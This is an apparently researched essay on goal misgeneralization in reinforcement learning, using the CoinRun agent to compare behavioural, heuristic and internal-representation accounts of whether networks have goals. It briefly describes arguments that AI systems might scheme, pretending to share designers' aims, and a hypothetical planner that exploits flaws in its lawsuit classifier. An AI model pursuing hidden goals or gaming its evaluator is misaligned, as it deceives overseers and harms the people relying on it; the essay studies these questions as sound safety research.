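D(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over all devices d under consideration.

The prior, η, is the weight that each reward function or device has before anyone looks at the behaviour. p(τ | R) is the probability that something pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ, and p(τ | d) is the probability that device d would. Langosco and colleagues call A the agent mixture and D the device mixture because A is a weighted average over reward functions and D is a weighted average over devices. Their criterion is that A(τ) > D(τ). The same quantities rank the possible goals, since the probability of R after seeing the trajectory is proportional to p(τ | R) · η(R).

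### The calculation

Orseau and colleagues devised both mixtures to turn Dennett's stances into probabilities. They give the two hypotheses equal prior weight, so the probability that a system is an agent is A/(A + D). To allow for imperfect agents, they assume that an agent takes one of the best available actions except when it errs. The error rate is unknown, so they average over all rates from 0 to 1.

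Suppose a system takes a path of 20 moves through a maze, and every move is the only best one for reaching a certain square. If we knew the square was the goal, the path would have a probability of 1/21 after averaging over error rates. If any of 400 squares could equally well be the goal, the path's probability under the agent mixture is at least 1/400 × 1/21, or 1 in 8,400. Guessing each move at random from four directions would produce the same path with a probability of about 1 in a trillion.

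Researchers usually report such probabilities as negative logarithms, so a lower score means a better prediction. In this example, the agent description scores about 9.0 and guessing scores 27.7. The score also measures the length of the message needed to transmit the path using that description, in units of about 1.44 bits. Comparing the two scores is therefore a numerical version of Dennett's compression test.

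Langosco and colleagues computed the mixtures for four kinds of trajectory in a grid of 20 by 20 squares:

| Trajectory | Agent score | Device score | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position, shortest path to it | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved, shortest path to its old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| New starting point, random steps unless they meet the memorized path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
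| Goal moved, shortest path to its new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

In the second row, which represents goal misgeneralization, the agent description beats the device description by 15.9, making the trajectory about 8 million times more probable under the agent description. In the third row, which represents capability failure, the device description is better by 3, a factor of about 20.

Neither description predicts the trajectories in the third row better than guesswork does. Those trajectories consist of up to 50 moves in four directions, and guessing 50 such moves at random scores 69.3. By Dennett's test, there is hardly any pattern to find. The policy is classified as a device because there are only two options and the agent description does slightly worse, so this narrow win does not mean that the device description explains the failure.

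The calculation is also a weaker test of the theory than it may appear from the table, because the researchers constructed these trajectories by rule instead of recording them from a trained network. For the second row, the rule was to take the shortest path to the old goal. The result shows that the criterion gives the right answer when the answer is known in advance.

Nobody did this calculation for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues did it only for this small gridworld, and they acknowledge that useful priors over goals are generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues had also tested the method only in small gridworlds. The claim that the CoinRun agent meets the formal definition therefore rests on people's judgement of its behaviour.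 One of the researchers, David Krueger, proposed the definition after the team had run the experiments and released a first version of the work.

### How the priors affect the verdict

Someone who initially thought devices were a thousand times more common than agents would still call the policy in the second row an agent. The conclusion depends much more on which devices and goals the calculation includes.

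The devices in the gridworld can react only to the type of cell directly ahead of them and to their last move, which is a severe handicap in a maze. The agents have access to their row and column and the best route from there. If a device could also observe its position, it could store the whole route to the old goal as a table of the next step from every square. A device that followed this table without error would match the agent's score of 14.1 if its prior weight were about 1 in 1.3 million. A prior spread evenly over all of the roughly 4⁴⁰⁰ possible tables would give this device far less weight, but a prior that favours orderly tables could give it more.

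The layout of the environment also matters. If the path runs straight to the right-hand edge of an empty grid of the same size, the agent description still has to specify one goal among 400 squares. The device description needs only the instruction "if the last move was right and the cell ahead is empty, move right", which a quarter of all devices contain, and perhaps one more instruction for the first move. The penalty for possible errors is the same for both descriptions. Under the same priors, the odds favour the device description by about 25 to 1. CoinRun is somewhere between this empty grid and a maze, since the agent mostly runs to the right but has to time its jumps, so the gridworld result does not automatically apply to it.

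Orseau and colleagues show how much depends on the list of goals. They moved a triangle around a grid containing four coloured balloons, and reaching each balloon was one of only four possible goals. Their scores for five of the paths were:

| Path | Agent score | Device score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 11.3 | 18.2 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 72.0 | 83.5 | Agent |
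| Round in circles | 37.5 | 18.0 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 45.6 | 20.1 | Device |
| Towards one balloon, then another, if goals can change | 30.3 | 64.5 | Agent |
| The same path, if the goal must stay fixed | 92.1 | 64.5 | Device |

The last two rows describe the same path and use the same devices. They differ only in the assumption about whether an agent can change its mind, and changing that assumption reverses the verdict. The verdict on the path along the walls is also open to doubt. Orseau and colleagues admit that it may be tempting to describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls, but they find a reactive rule simpler. The calculation never compared these two descriptions, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals.

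Orseau and colleagues also consider a universal prior, which includes every device that a computer program could implement and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of these programs contain a goal and a planner, so any agent can be redescribed as a device whose program is longer by a fixed amount. This limits how much more probable the agent description can be than the device description. To address this, the researchers suggest penalizing devices for the computing time they need. But then almost everything may look like an agent, so they also propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. These adjustments are sensible, but the observed behaviour does not determine them.

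Orseau and colleagues accept this consequence. They call their definition "relative" in their subtitle and describe the resulting probability as subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and deny that any measure of goal-directedness is objective. Anyone who claims that CoinRun satisfies the formal definition has to specify which devices and goals they mean.

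### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they do not sort systems into agents and devices. They measure how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. They call the measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy π and a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome, the formula is

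MEG(π, U) = max over q of E[ Σ ( ln q(a | s) − ln (1/n) ) ].

The sum covers all the decisions in an episode. In each one, a is the action taken, s is what the policy observes and n is the number of available actions. E is the average over the policy's actual behaviour, and q is a model of what something pursuing U would do. The formula uses the q that predicts best out of a family of policies. For each achievable average score on U, the family contains the most random policy that gets that score. (This randomness is called entropy, hence the name.) Because the family covers all levels of success, a system can pursue a goal badly and still count as pursuing it.

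In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, sees cheese on the left or the right with equal probability, and makes one move. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best model in the family also does so 80% of the time, and the average log-probability it assigns to the mouse's moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards cheese. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

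A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts the mouse's movements just as well. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such a policy could get a negative score, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

We can turn the toy example into a version of CoinRun by replacing the cheese with a coin and the mouse with an agent that always goes right.

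| Supposed goal | Coin always on the right | Coin on either side at random |
|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | 0.69 | 0 |
| Get to the right-hand side | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The scores are identical in training and differ once the coin moves, which matches the standard reading of the experiment. But they don't depend on why the agent goes right, so an agent with only a reflex to go right would get the same scores. Distinguishing a reflex from a goal would again require something like the gate in the corridor.

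MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a policy's actions affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the policy is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. This makes the equality in the training column unsurprising. In a corridor where the coin is always in cell 5, the agent's actions affect whether it gets the coin only through its position, so no behaviour there could be stronger evidence of a goal about the coin than of a goal about position.

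Their experiments use a small grid with a cliff, where the agent has to cross from one corner to another. As they made the policy more random, its score fell towards zero. They then made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. An optimal policy's score, measured against its actual reward, fell because more policies succeeded by accident. But when they searched for the utility function that best predicted the policy, the score stayed high. The policy headed for the nearest goal squares, so it fitted a narrower goal that rewarded only those. The goal that best predicts behaviour can therefore differ from the training goal even when the agent is doing exactly what its designers wanted.

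The score also depends on the experimenter's choices. If the outcomes include the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because the goal of taking exactly those actions predicts them perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend measuring goals over other variables, such as positions. The score also reflects only the situations the policy gets into, so two almost identical policies can receive very different scores if their first moves lead them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal might be one that keeps predicting behaviour when circumstances change, but they leave this idea to future work.

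### The objection that too many things would have goals

If a thing has a goal whenever attributing one successfully predicts its behaviour, almost anything may have goals. Dennett applies the intentional stance to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious about concluding that it is spring", and to lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting to find the best way to ground. He also considers a lectern, whose staying still can be predicted by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there.

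The lectern is easy to exclude, since attributing a desire to it adds no predictive power when everyone already knew it would stay put. MEG also excludes it, because a system always scores zero for outcomes it cannot affect. The same rule applies to an example from Rajcic and Søgaard, who consider the behavioural definition too permissive without qualification. In a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way for a mouse to get cheese as any other, but MEG gives the mouse a score of zero for that goal.

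A thermostat is a harder case, because it does affect the temperature and "it wants the room at 20 degrees" does predict what it will do. The best reply is that prediction comes in degrees, and that a goal has to be compared with the mechanical description it would replace. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat "on the knife edge" for this reason. "If it is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature near the setting", so the goal adds almost nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett sets a similar condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to different senses. Its goal unites these behaviours, and no single physiological mechanism covers just them, whereas one mechanism covers everything a thermostat does.

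Dennett describes how a thermostat could move up the scale. A simple thermostat could just as well control the water level in a tank, so little about it is specific to heat. If engineers enabled it to see occupants shivering, hear their complaints, choose a fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer, its mechanism would become far more complicated, but "it keeps the room warm" would remain a short and accurate summary of what it does.

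MEG alone does not support this reply, because it compares a goal with random guessing, not with a simple mechanism. A thermostat that makes the uniquely best choice every time gets the highest available score, and its total grows with every decision. Ranking it below an animal requires a comparison with simple mechanisms, which brings back the dependence on priors.

*Discovering Agents* proposes a stricter test, under which a system is an agent only if it would adapt if its actions had different effects. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so it is not an agent. The thermostat together with its designers would be one, because the designers would have built it differently. But most reinforcement learning agents also adapt only if someone retrains them. The trained CoinRun agent would therefore probably fail the test too, which would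 rule out the claim that it has a wrong goal.

A language model tested by Shah and colleagues is a harder case than the thermostat because they present it as an example of goal misgeneralization. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked redundant questions such as "What's 6?" before answering. Shah and colleagues describe its misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering.

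This sounds like a quirk of format described as a goal. Shah and colleagues require that the goal correspond to a "non-trivial task" on which the model scores close to the optimum, but they don't say how to tell which tasks are trivial. A better guide is how well the goal predicts behaviour compared with simpler descriptions. It predicts more than "it copies the format of the examples", since a model that only copied the format would ask two questions every time. But "ask about the first term, then about any remaining unknowns, then answer" is hardly longer than the goal description and predicts the same dialogues. The model is therefore near the thermostat's end of the scale. It would be further up the scale if it found other ways to ask its question when something prevented the usual one, but the experiment did not test for this.

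The CoinRun agent is harder to classify. The goal "get to the end of the level" predicts its running, jumping and dodging in levels it has never seen. But the rule "move right and jump at obstacles" might predict its behaviour nearly as well, and nobody has measured the difference.

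## The view that the agent follows learned heuristics

A rule like "move right and jump at obstacles" predicts the agent's behaviour well, and reinforcement learning readily produces such rules, which also counts in its favour. On this view, the CoinRun agent is a set of learned heuristics, and attributing a goal to it adds nothing to the explanation. The agent ran past the coin because it had never learned a rule for stopping or turning back.

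The agent's construction makes it plausible that it follows learned heuristics. Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks, which carry nothing over from one step to the next, so the agent chooses each button press from the current screen alone and cannot remember an earlier plan. If it has a destination, the network must work it out again from every frame, whereas a rule that maps screens to button presses needs no destination. The failure doesn't require memory, since these agents had none, but a lack of memory doesn't cause it either, since Shah and colleagues got the same failure from a network with memory.

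### How training builds a rule

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method. The agent plays for a while, picking actions according to the probabilities its network gives. An action's advantage is how much better it turned out than the critic predicted. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more probable in similar situations and those with a negative advantage less probable. PPO also limits how much the policy can change in one round, because large changes can destabilize training.

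A network with only two weights is enough to show the effect. Suppose it can press "right" or "left" and has two detectors, one for open ground ahead and one for a coin ahead. Each detector's output, x, is 1 if the thing is there and 0 if not. The network multiplies each output by a weight and adds the results to get a score, z, and the probability of pressing "right" is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Both weights start at zero, so p starts at 0.5. Each time the agent presses "right", a basic policy-gradient method changes each weight by

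α · A · (1 − p) · x,

where α is the learning rate and A is the advantage.

Suppose the agent happens to press "right" ten times in a row over open ground and reaches the coin, which is in view only for the last press. If every press has an advantage of 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the algorithm updates the weights at the end, the ground weight grows by 0.5 and the coin weight by 0.05. The probability of pressing "right" on open ground rises from 0.50 to 0.62, and it is only about 0.01 higher when a coin is also in view.

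Further training doesn't correct this imbalance. As p approaches 1, the factor 1 − p shrinks, and at p = 0.99 each successful press changes the weights only a fiftieth as much as it did at the start. By then the ground rule gets the agent to the coin almost every time, and the coin weight has nearly stopped growing. A third weight, for a coin behind the agent, would still be exactly zero, because the coin was never behind the agent in training.

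The agent can learn to jump in the same way. If the critic predicts a reward of 8 and the agent runs into a saw, the advantage is −8, and running right becomes less likely when a saw is directly ahead. Jumps that clear the saw turn out better than predicted and become more likely.

None of this requires the network to represent an end state. The formula contains only the agent's action, what was on the screen and a number from the critic, which does depend on the future. The critic's estimate tends to rise as the agent moves right, so the agent can learn from its early steps long before the coin appears. But the critic has no part in choosing actions, and it may have learned a different proxy from the actor's. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that use simpler features than the intended goal or are denser, meaning they provide feedback more often. Moving right seems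 to meet both conditions.

The formula also suggests why a few randomly placed coins help. If the agent runs past a coin on a ledge, it doesn't get the expected reward, the advantage turns negative, and only a rule that responds to the coin can do better. The resulting agent needn't have a goal. It could follow the rule "head for the coin if it is on the screen, otherwise move right", which would explain why agents trained with coins in the last 20% of the level went on to collect them anywhere.

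The toy network had its detectors from the start, but the CoinRun network had to learn its own from pixels and could have learned something more elaborate, such as a representation of where the level ends. The calculation shows that training would strengthen the simple rule, and that success in the training levels is not evidence that a network has learned anything beyond that rule.

### The same failure in image classifiers

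Image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures, fail in a similar way when they rely on a feature that accompanied the right label in training but isn't the one the designers had in mind. Researchers call this shortcut learning. For example, if every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the classifier may learn to detect grass and then miss a cow on a beach. People explain this mistake without attributing a goal to the classifier.

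The CoinRun agent is similar to an image classifier. It takes in one image and outputs probabilities for a fixed list of labels, which in its case are buttons. If a shortcut fully explains why a classifier misses the cow, we need a reason to explain the agent's failure to get the coin differently.

Langosco and colleagues make the comparison themselves, citing Geirhos and colleagues' 2020 work on shortcuts, but they give a reason to treat the two cases differently. They argue that capabilities and goals can be formally separated in reinforcement learning. Capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to understanding the reward function. In a classifier, capabilities and goals are hard to tell apart.

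Unlike a classifier's outputs, an agent's outputs also affect what it sees next. Hundreds of button presses combine to take the agent to the end of the level, whereas a classifier's answers are separate. If something knocks the agent back, it sets off again. This looks more like pursuing a goal, but a rule can also explain it, since an agent that has been knocked back sees open ground ahead and presses "right" again.

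### Turner's argument and shard theory

The best-known general argument for thinking about training in this way is Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that reward is better understood by its effect on the network: it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". This differs from the view, which people often assume, that a trained agent will try to get reward.

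In one of Turner's examples, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens rules such as "if the trash detector is active near the centre of view, grab". These rules are about trash and not the button, because the robot is dealing with trash when the button is pressed. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no motive to press it. Turner compares this with a robot that learns in a blue room. Nobody expects that robot to end up caring about blue walls, though they were present every time it succeeded.

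Turner argues that training selects for whatever always accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for getting reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a certain square, and that square holds the only red object, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching the square and for reaching red objects. Similarly, in CoinRun, reaching the coin always coincided with reaching the end of the level during training.

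Turner later narrowed the essay in two edits. The original version described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, which is still a common summary of the idea. In November 2022, he withdrew that description as "not true in general" for policy-gradient methods. He now writes that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. In the two-weight network, for example, the first presses of "right" happened by chance. Both weights were zero, so the ground detector contributed nothing to them. Training still strengthened the detector's influence because it was active at the time.

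In 2023, Turner added that the essay is about policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the environment, such as PPO. The CoinRun agents were trained with PPO, so they are within its scope. This restriction matters because the pseudonymous writer gwern argues that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms, an objection that *When is reward ever the optimization target* discusses. Turner agrees that reward is the target for AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes reward by definition.

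However, the essay supports only part of the heuristics view. An agent that doesn't aim at reward may still aim at something else, and Turner expects that intelligent agents will. He describes a trash robot intelligent enough to refuse to press its own button because it foresees that it would then stop putting trash away. A robot that reasons like this has a goal in any ordinary sense.

Shard theory, which Turner developed with Quintin Pope, covers the range between a reflex and a goal of that kind. Udell and Noosphere89 define shards as computations that become active in particular contexts and steer behaviour, and they apply the term to both brains and artificial networks. The theory began as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a person who sees a friend smile. The person's brain registers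 a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or tell a joke. This forms a shard that influences later decisions when friends are involved.

An agent that follows learned heuristics has no single goal that governs all its choices. In CoinRun, open ground might activate a strong tendency to move right, an obstacle a tendency to jump, and a nearby coin a weak tendency to move towards the coin. This would explain why the agents missed a visible coin slightly less often than an invisible one, which the goal "get to the end of the level" does not explain. An agent from the maze experiment with cheese in the corner shows hints of such tendencies. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* describes many channels in a late layer that seem to mean "go up", "go right" and so on, though a network could also compute these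 directions from a destination it represents internally.

Shard theory's weakness is its vagueness. When it was introduced, it did not define shards precisely enough to identify them in a given network, and with enough shards one could explain almost any behaviour after the fact. Its defenders reply that a shard must come from something that training reinforced in similar contexts. This would rule out, for instance, a shard for turning back towards coins in the original CoinRun agent.

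### Goals as summaries of behaviour

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, make a broader claim about what goals are. They are responding to the argument that future AI systems will probably scheme, meaning they will pretend to share their designers' aims while planning to pursue others. According to that argument, a very wide range of goals would give a system reason to scheme, so training will probably produce one of them. Belrose and Pope object that this treats a goal as a separate component, a slot that training could fill in many ways, which they call goal realism.

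Their alternative is goal reductionism, which treats talk of goals as a way of categorizing patterns in behaviour. On this view, the system learns "a bunch of contextually-activated heuristics", which people may or may not choose to summarize as a goal.

One argument for this view is that a goal slot would be inefficient. A system that could pursue any goal would have to retain information it doesn't need for its present goal, and it couldn't use shortcuts that work for only one task. Training on a single task should therefore produce a specialized system. This argument applies well to CoinRun, where the objective was the same in every level and a goal slot would have had no use.

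Belrose and Pope also argue that knowing a system's internal objective may not help us much in predicting its behaviour. They imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes many plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With a huge number of proposals, they expect the system to pick plans that exploit flaws in the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate, rather than cunning ways of avoiding lawsuits. The example is imaginary and depends on a classifier that is easy to fool. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that we could predict what a network will do from an objective found inside it.

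Their third argument starts from a puzzle the philosopher Jerry Fodor posed about frogs. A frog snaps at flies, and where it lives, small black dots are usually flies. Snapping at dots feeds it just as well as snapping at flies, so natural selection cannot favour one of these aims over the other. Fodor took this to be a problem for the theory of natural selection. Following another philosopher, Alex Rosenberg, Belrose and Pope conclude instead that the frog has no aim with such precise content. Similarly, the CoinRun agent pressed the buttons that worked during training, and we needn't suppose there is a fact about whether it was "really" after the coin or the end of the level.

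Belrose and Pope find this reassuring, since training then only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to encounter. But CoinRun is an awkward case for them, because the agent behaved well in every situation that training prepared it for and stopped doing so when researchers moved the coin. They acknowledge that it is a major open question which learned patterns will have more influence in unfamiliar situations.

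Belrose and Pope count Dennett as a reductionist too. He would agree that there is no goal slot, but he considers a goal real if it predicts behavior well. Belrose and Pope consider such a goal only a label that people apply afterwards, so it gives no reason to expect behavior that the heuristics wouldn't produce.

### A policy made only of rules

It is hard to tell from a neural network's weights whether it follows rules. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained agents that definitely do, because each policy is a decision tree. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of simple tests. For example, a tree in Marton's *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) decides whether a bank should grant credit. It refuses customers who already have a loan, then those with a balance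 below 10,354.5, then those no older than 26.5 years, and approves the rest.

The method, called SYMPOL, trains a tree with PPO, the same algorithm that trained the CoinRun agents. The actor is a tree, and the critic is an ordinary neural network. Once redundant branches are removed, the trees have about 50 nodes on average, few enough for a person to read.

One of these trees drives a car out of a valley. The engine is too weak to climb the hill directly, so the car has to rock back and forth to build up speed. The tree's main rule is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving, with the car's position largely determining how hard, though someone watching would say that the car backs away from the hill in order to get a run at it. The tree scored 94 on average, compared with 95 for a neural network.

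When an agent moves away from a destination in order to reach it, people readily take the detour as a sign of a goal. The closed gate in the corridor was based on this idea, but the car shows that a rule only slightly more complicated than "press right" can produce a useful detour.

Marton and colleagues also describe a tree that failed when conditions changed. In a grid world called DistShift, the agent has to reach a goal square in the top right corner without stepping into lava. The goal and the lava stayed in the same places throughout training, and the tree scored 0.94, close to the neural network's 0.95. The researchers read the tree and found that the agent had essentially learned to keep an empty space on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and not to step into lava. That was enough to reach the goal in the training layout. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent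 got stuck, and so did agents with neural networks.

Marton and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, but getting stuck is closer to a capability failure, so the tree isn't a close match for the CoinRun agent. The case still shows that a policy can seem to head for a goal throughout training and consist only of local rules. It cannot show that the CoinRun network also consists only of such rules, since a tree can't contain anything else and a network might have learned something different.

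The researchers then retrained the tree with the goal and lava in random positions, and it solved the new grids. They report that the agent had learned to avoid lava and walls and to identify the goal and walk into it. This describes the agent by what it is trying to reach, much as one would describe an agent that has a goal, although "the goal" here is a square on the grid. However, the retrained policy is still a decision tree like the first.

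### Whether both descriptions can be true

Defenders of the predictive view can reply that the heuristics may be how the agent pursues its goal, in which case the two explanations would not conflict.

The human case makes this objection hard to dismiss. Turner's description of someone eating pizza with friends includes the thought that the pizza shop is nearby, a routine for taking out a wallet, and a rule to take a bite if the slice is near the mouth and the person isn't already chewing. The person still wants pizza, and if goals could not be made of such parts, people would have no goals.

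Shard theorists accept that goals are made of such parts, and treat the difference between the CoinRun agent and a person as one of degree. Belrose and Pope apply reductionism to people as well, and some of the philosophers they cite, including Rosenberg, Paul Churchland and Patricia Churchland, deny that human mental states are about anything in the world. The case against a goal in CoinRun requires only that the goal and the heuristics sometimes lead to different predictions about the agent's behaviour, and that the predictions based on heuristics are then more accurate. The predictions would differ if something blocked the agent's usual route, as the gate did in the corridor. Both descriptions can be true of the same agent, but only if its heuristics can get it to the end by different routes.

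People who hold this view also need to say what would count as a goal, since they could otherwise explain any behaviour by adding more rules. Turner gives a test for one goal, reward. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. This test is lenient, because the agent doesn't have to represent reward or search for ways to get it. When the coin and the end of the level are in different places, the CoinRun agent generally chooses the end, so it would pass a similar test for being an "end-of-level optimizer" even if it had only a habit of moving right.

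Shard theorists have proposed a stricter test, which is whether the agent will make a sacrifice to get something. If it takes a detour to reach one thing and so delays getting another that it also pursues, it must care about the first to some extent. The slightly higher rate of hits on visible coins might come from such detours, or the sight of a coin might merely disturb the agent's jumps, and we can't tell which from the rate alone. Shard theorists also distinguish shards that are little more than reflexes from those that pursue a particular outcome strategically in all contexts. By this standard, the CoinRun agent would have a goal if it reached the end of the level from situations that required quite different actions, including some that were never rewarded in training.

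Belrose and Pope set no threshold, but they argue that an agent's goal can't change unless its behaviour would also change in some possible scenario, because a difference that never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences. Anyone who attributes a goal to the CoinRun agent should therefore be able to describe a situation in which the goal and the proposed heuristics lead to different actions. By the same principle, if a set of rules matched the behaviour of a goal-directed agent in every possible scenario, Belrose and Pope would have no grounds for saying that one agent had a goal and the other did not. Saying that an agent only follows heuristics would then not rule out its having a goal, unless the two networks produced the behaviour in relevantly different ways.

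## The view that a goal must be found inside the network

On a third view, a network has a goal only if it contains an internal goal representation, which is a state that stands for an outcome and steers action towards it. The CoinRun agent has the goal of reaching the end of the level if some state in its network stands for the end of the level and the network uses that state to choose button presses. Otherwise it does not have that goal, even if the goal accurately predicts its behaviour.

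People who hold this view can explain why a goal should keep predicting behaviour in new situations. An agent that works out its actions from a destination can find another route when something blocks the usual one. If an agent only has a rule for moving right, its past success gives us no reason to expect it to find another route. The view also gives researchers something to look for, and several teams have looked inside game-playing networks.

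### Apparent goals and searched-for goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the search was done by its designer. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Evan Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance as one alternative.

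Training searches for network weights that earn high reward. If the resulting network also performs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer and call the objective that guides its search a mesa-objective. They distinguish this from the behavioural objective, which they define as whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Everything has a behavioural objective in this sense, but it can be uninformative. A bottle cap's, for example, is to behave like a bottle cap.

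Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. If its mesa-objective is to reach red things, then in a maze with blue doors it will navigate competently to some other red object. They expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective after a distribution shift, because that objective still guides its actions after training. In a footnote, they say they assume that search leads to coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

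Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization and that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. The objectives they propose for their agents are behavioural. Citing CoinRun as a case of a learned inner objective goes beyond what they claimed.

Requiring search is also stricter than requiring an internal goal representation, because an agent could represent a destination and head for it without comparing plans. The evidence from inside the networks has to be judged against both requirements.

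### What the CoinRun network detects

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined an agent they had trained on the original CoinRun. They used attribution, which divides a network's output into contributions from the activity in an earlier layer, to analyze the critic's estimate of the chance that the agent would complete the level. They grouped the contributions into a few features and labelled each by looking at the images that activated it most. There were features for buzzsaws, enemies and walls, and one for the coin, which usually raised the estimate. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step, apparently because the network mistook a yellow-brown shape beside a wall for a coin.

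To check their labels, the researchers edited the weights so that later layers no longer received the buzzsaw feature. The agent then failed 12.76% of levels by hitting a buzzsaw, up from 0.37%, and its other failures hardly changed. So the network detects buzzsaws and uses that information to choose actions. It must also detect them in other ways, because making the buzzsaws invisible raised the buzzsaw failure rate to 32.20%. The researchers made a similar edit for enemies moving left, but not for coins.

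The evidence about the coin feature therefore concerns the critic, not the actor. Even for the critic it is ambiguous, because coins and long walls both appeared at the end of every level. In a toy example from Hilton and colleagues, the critic's estimate should rise by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. A network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or it could add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The two networks would behave much the same in training, but attribution would make the coin look three times as important in the second.

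When jbkjr and Langosco applied the same tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the critic's estimate. Several features responded to coins, but they also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground, and none picked out coins regardless of their surroundings. They called the result "somewhat inconclusive". Jacob Hilton pointed out in a comment that they had used the modified levels both to select the features and to measure their influence, so they could have missed a coin feature whose influence was weak. If its influence did fall, he added, either the feature detected moved coins less strongly or the later layers gave a detected coin less weight, and probably both happened.

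Langosco and colleagues later tested the critic more directly by comparing its estimates for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. But the coin could affect the actor without affecting the critic, or the reverse, so this test still doesn't show what the actor uses.

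### A helper that reads the agent's features

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, came closer to examining the actor. They wanted a CoinRun agent to ask for help when it met something unfamiliar, such as a coin in the middle of a level. The help was an action chosen by a second agent that had trained with randomly placed coins.

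In the first attempts by Trinh and colleagues, the agent asked for help when it was unsure. They measured uncertainty by how evenly the agent's network spread probability over the possible actions. The agent rarely asked when it reached the misplaced coin. Most of its requests came at the far right wall, after it had run past the coin. They suggest that the agent realizes at that point that there is no coin to be found. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended as soon as the agent took the coin, so it had never had to choose what to do at the wall with no coin there.

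They then trained two helpers in the modified levels to decide at each step which agent should act. One helper received the screen as input, while the other received only the original agent's internal features, taken from the next-to-last layer of its policy network.

| What the helper receives | Asks for help, coin present | Asks for help, coin absent |
|---|---|---|
| The screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
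| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The helper that saw the screen learned to call in the second agent when a coin appeared. The helper that read the agent's features called it in near ledges, whether or not there was a coin. Many coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so this was a good strategy for a helper that couldn't tell where the coin was. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all.

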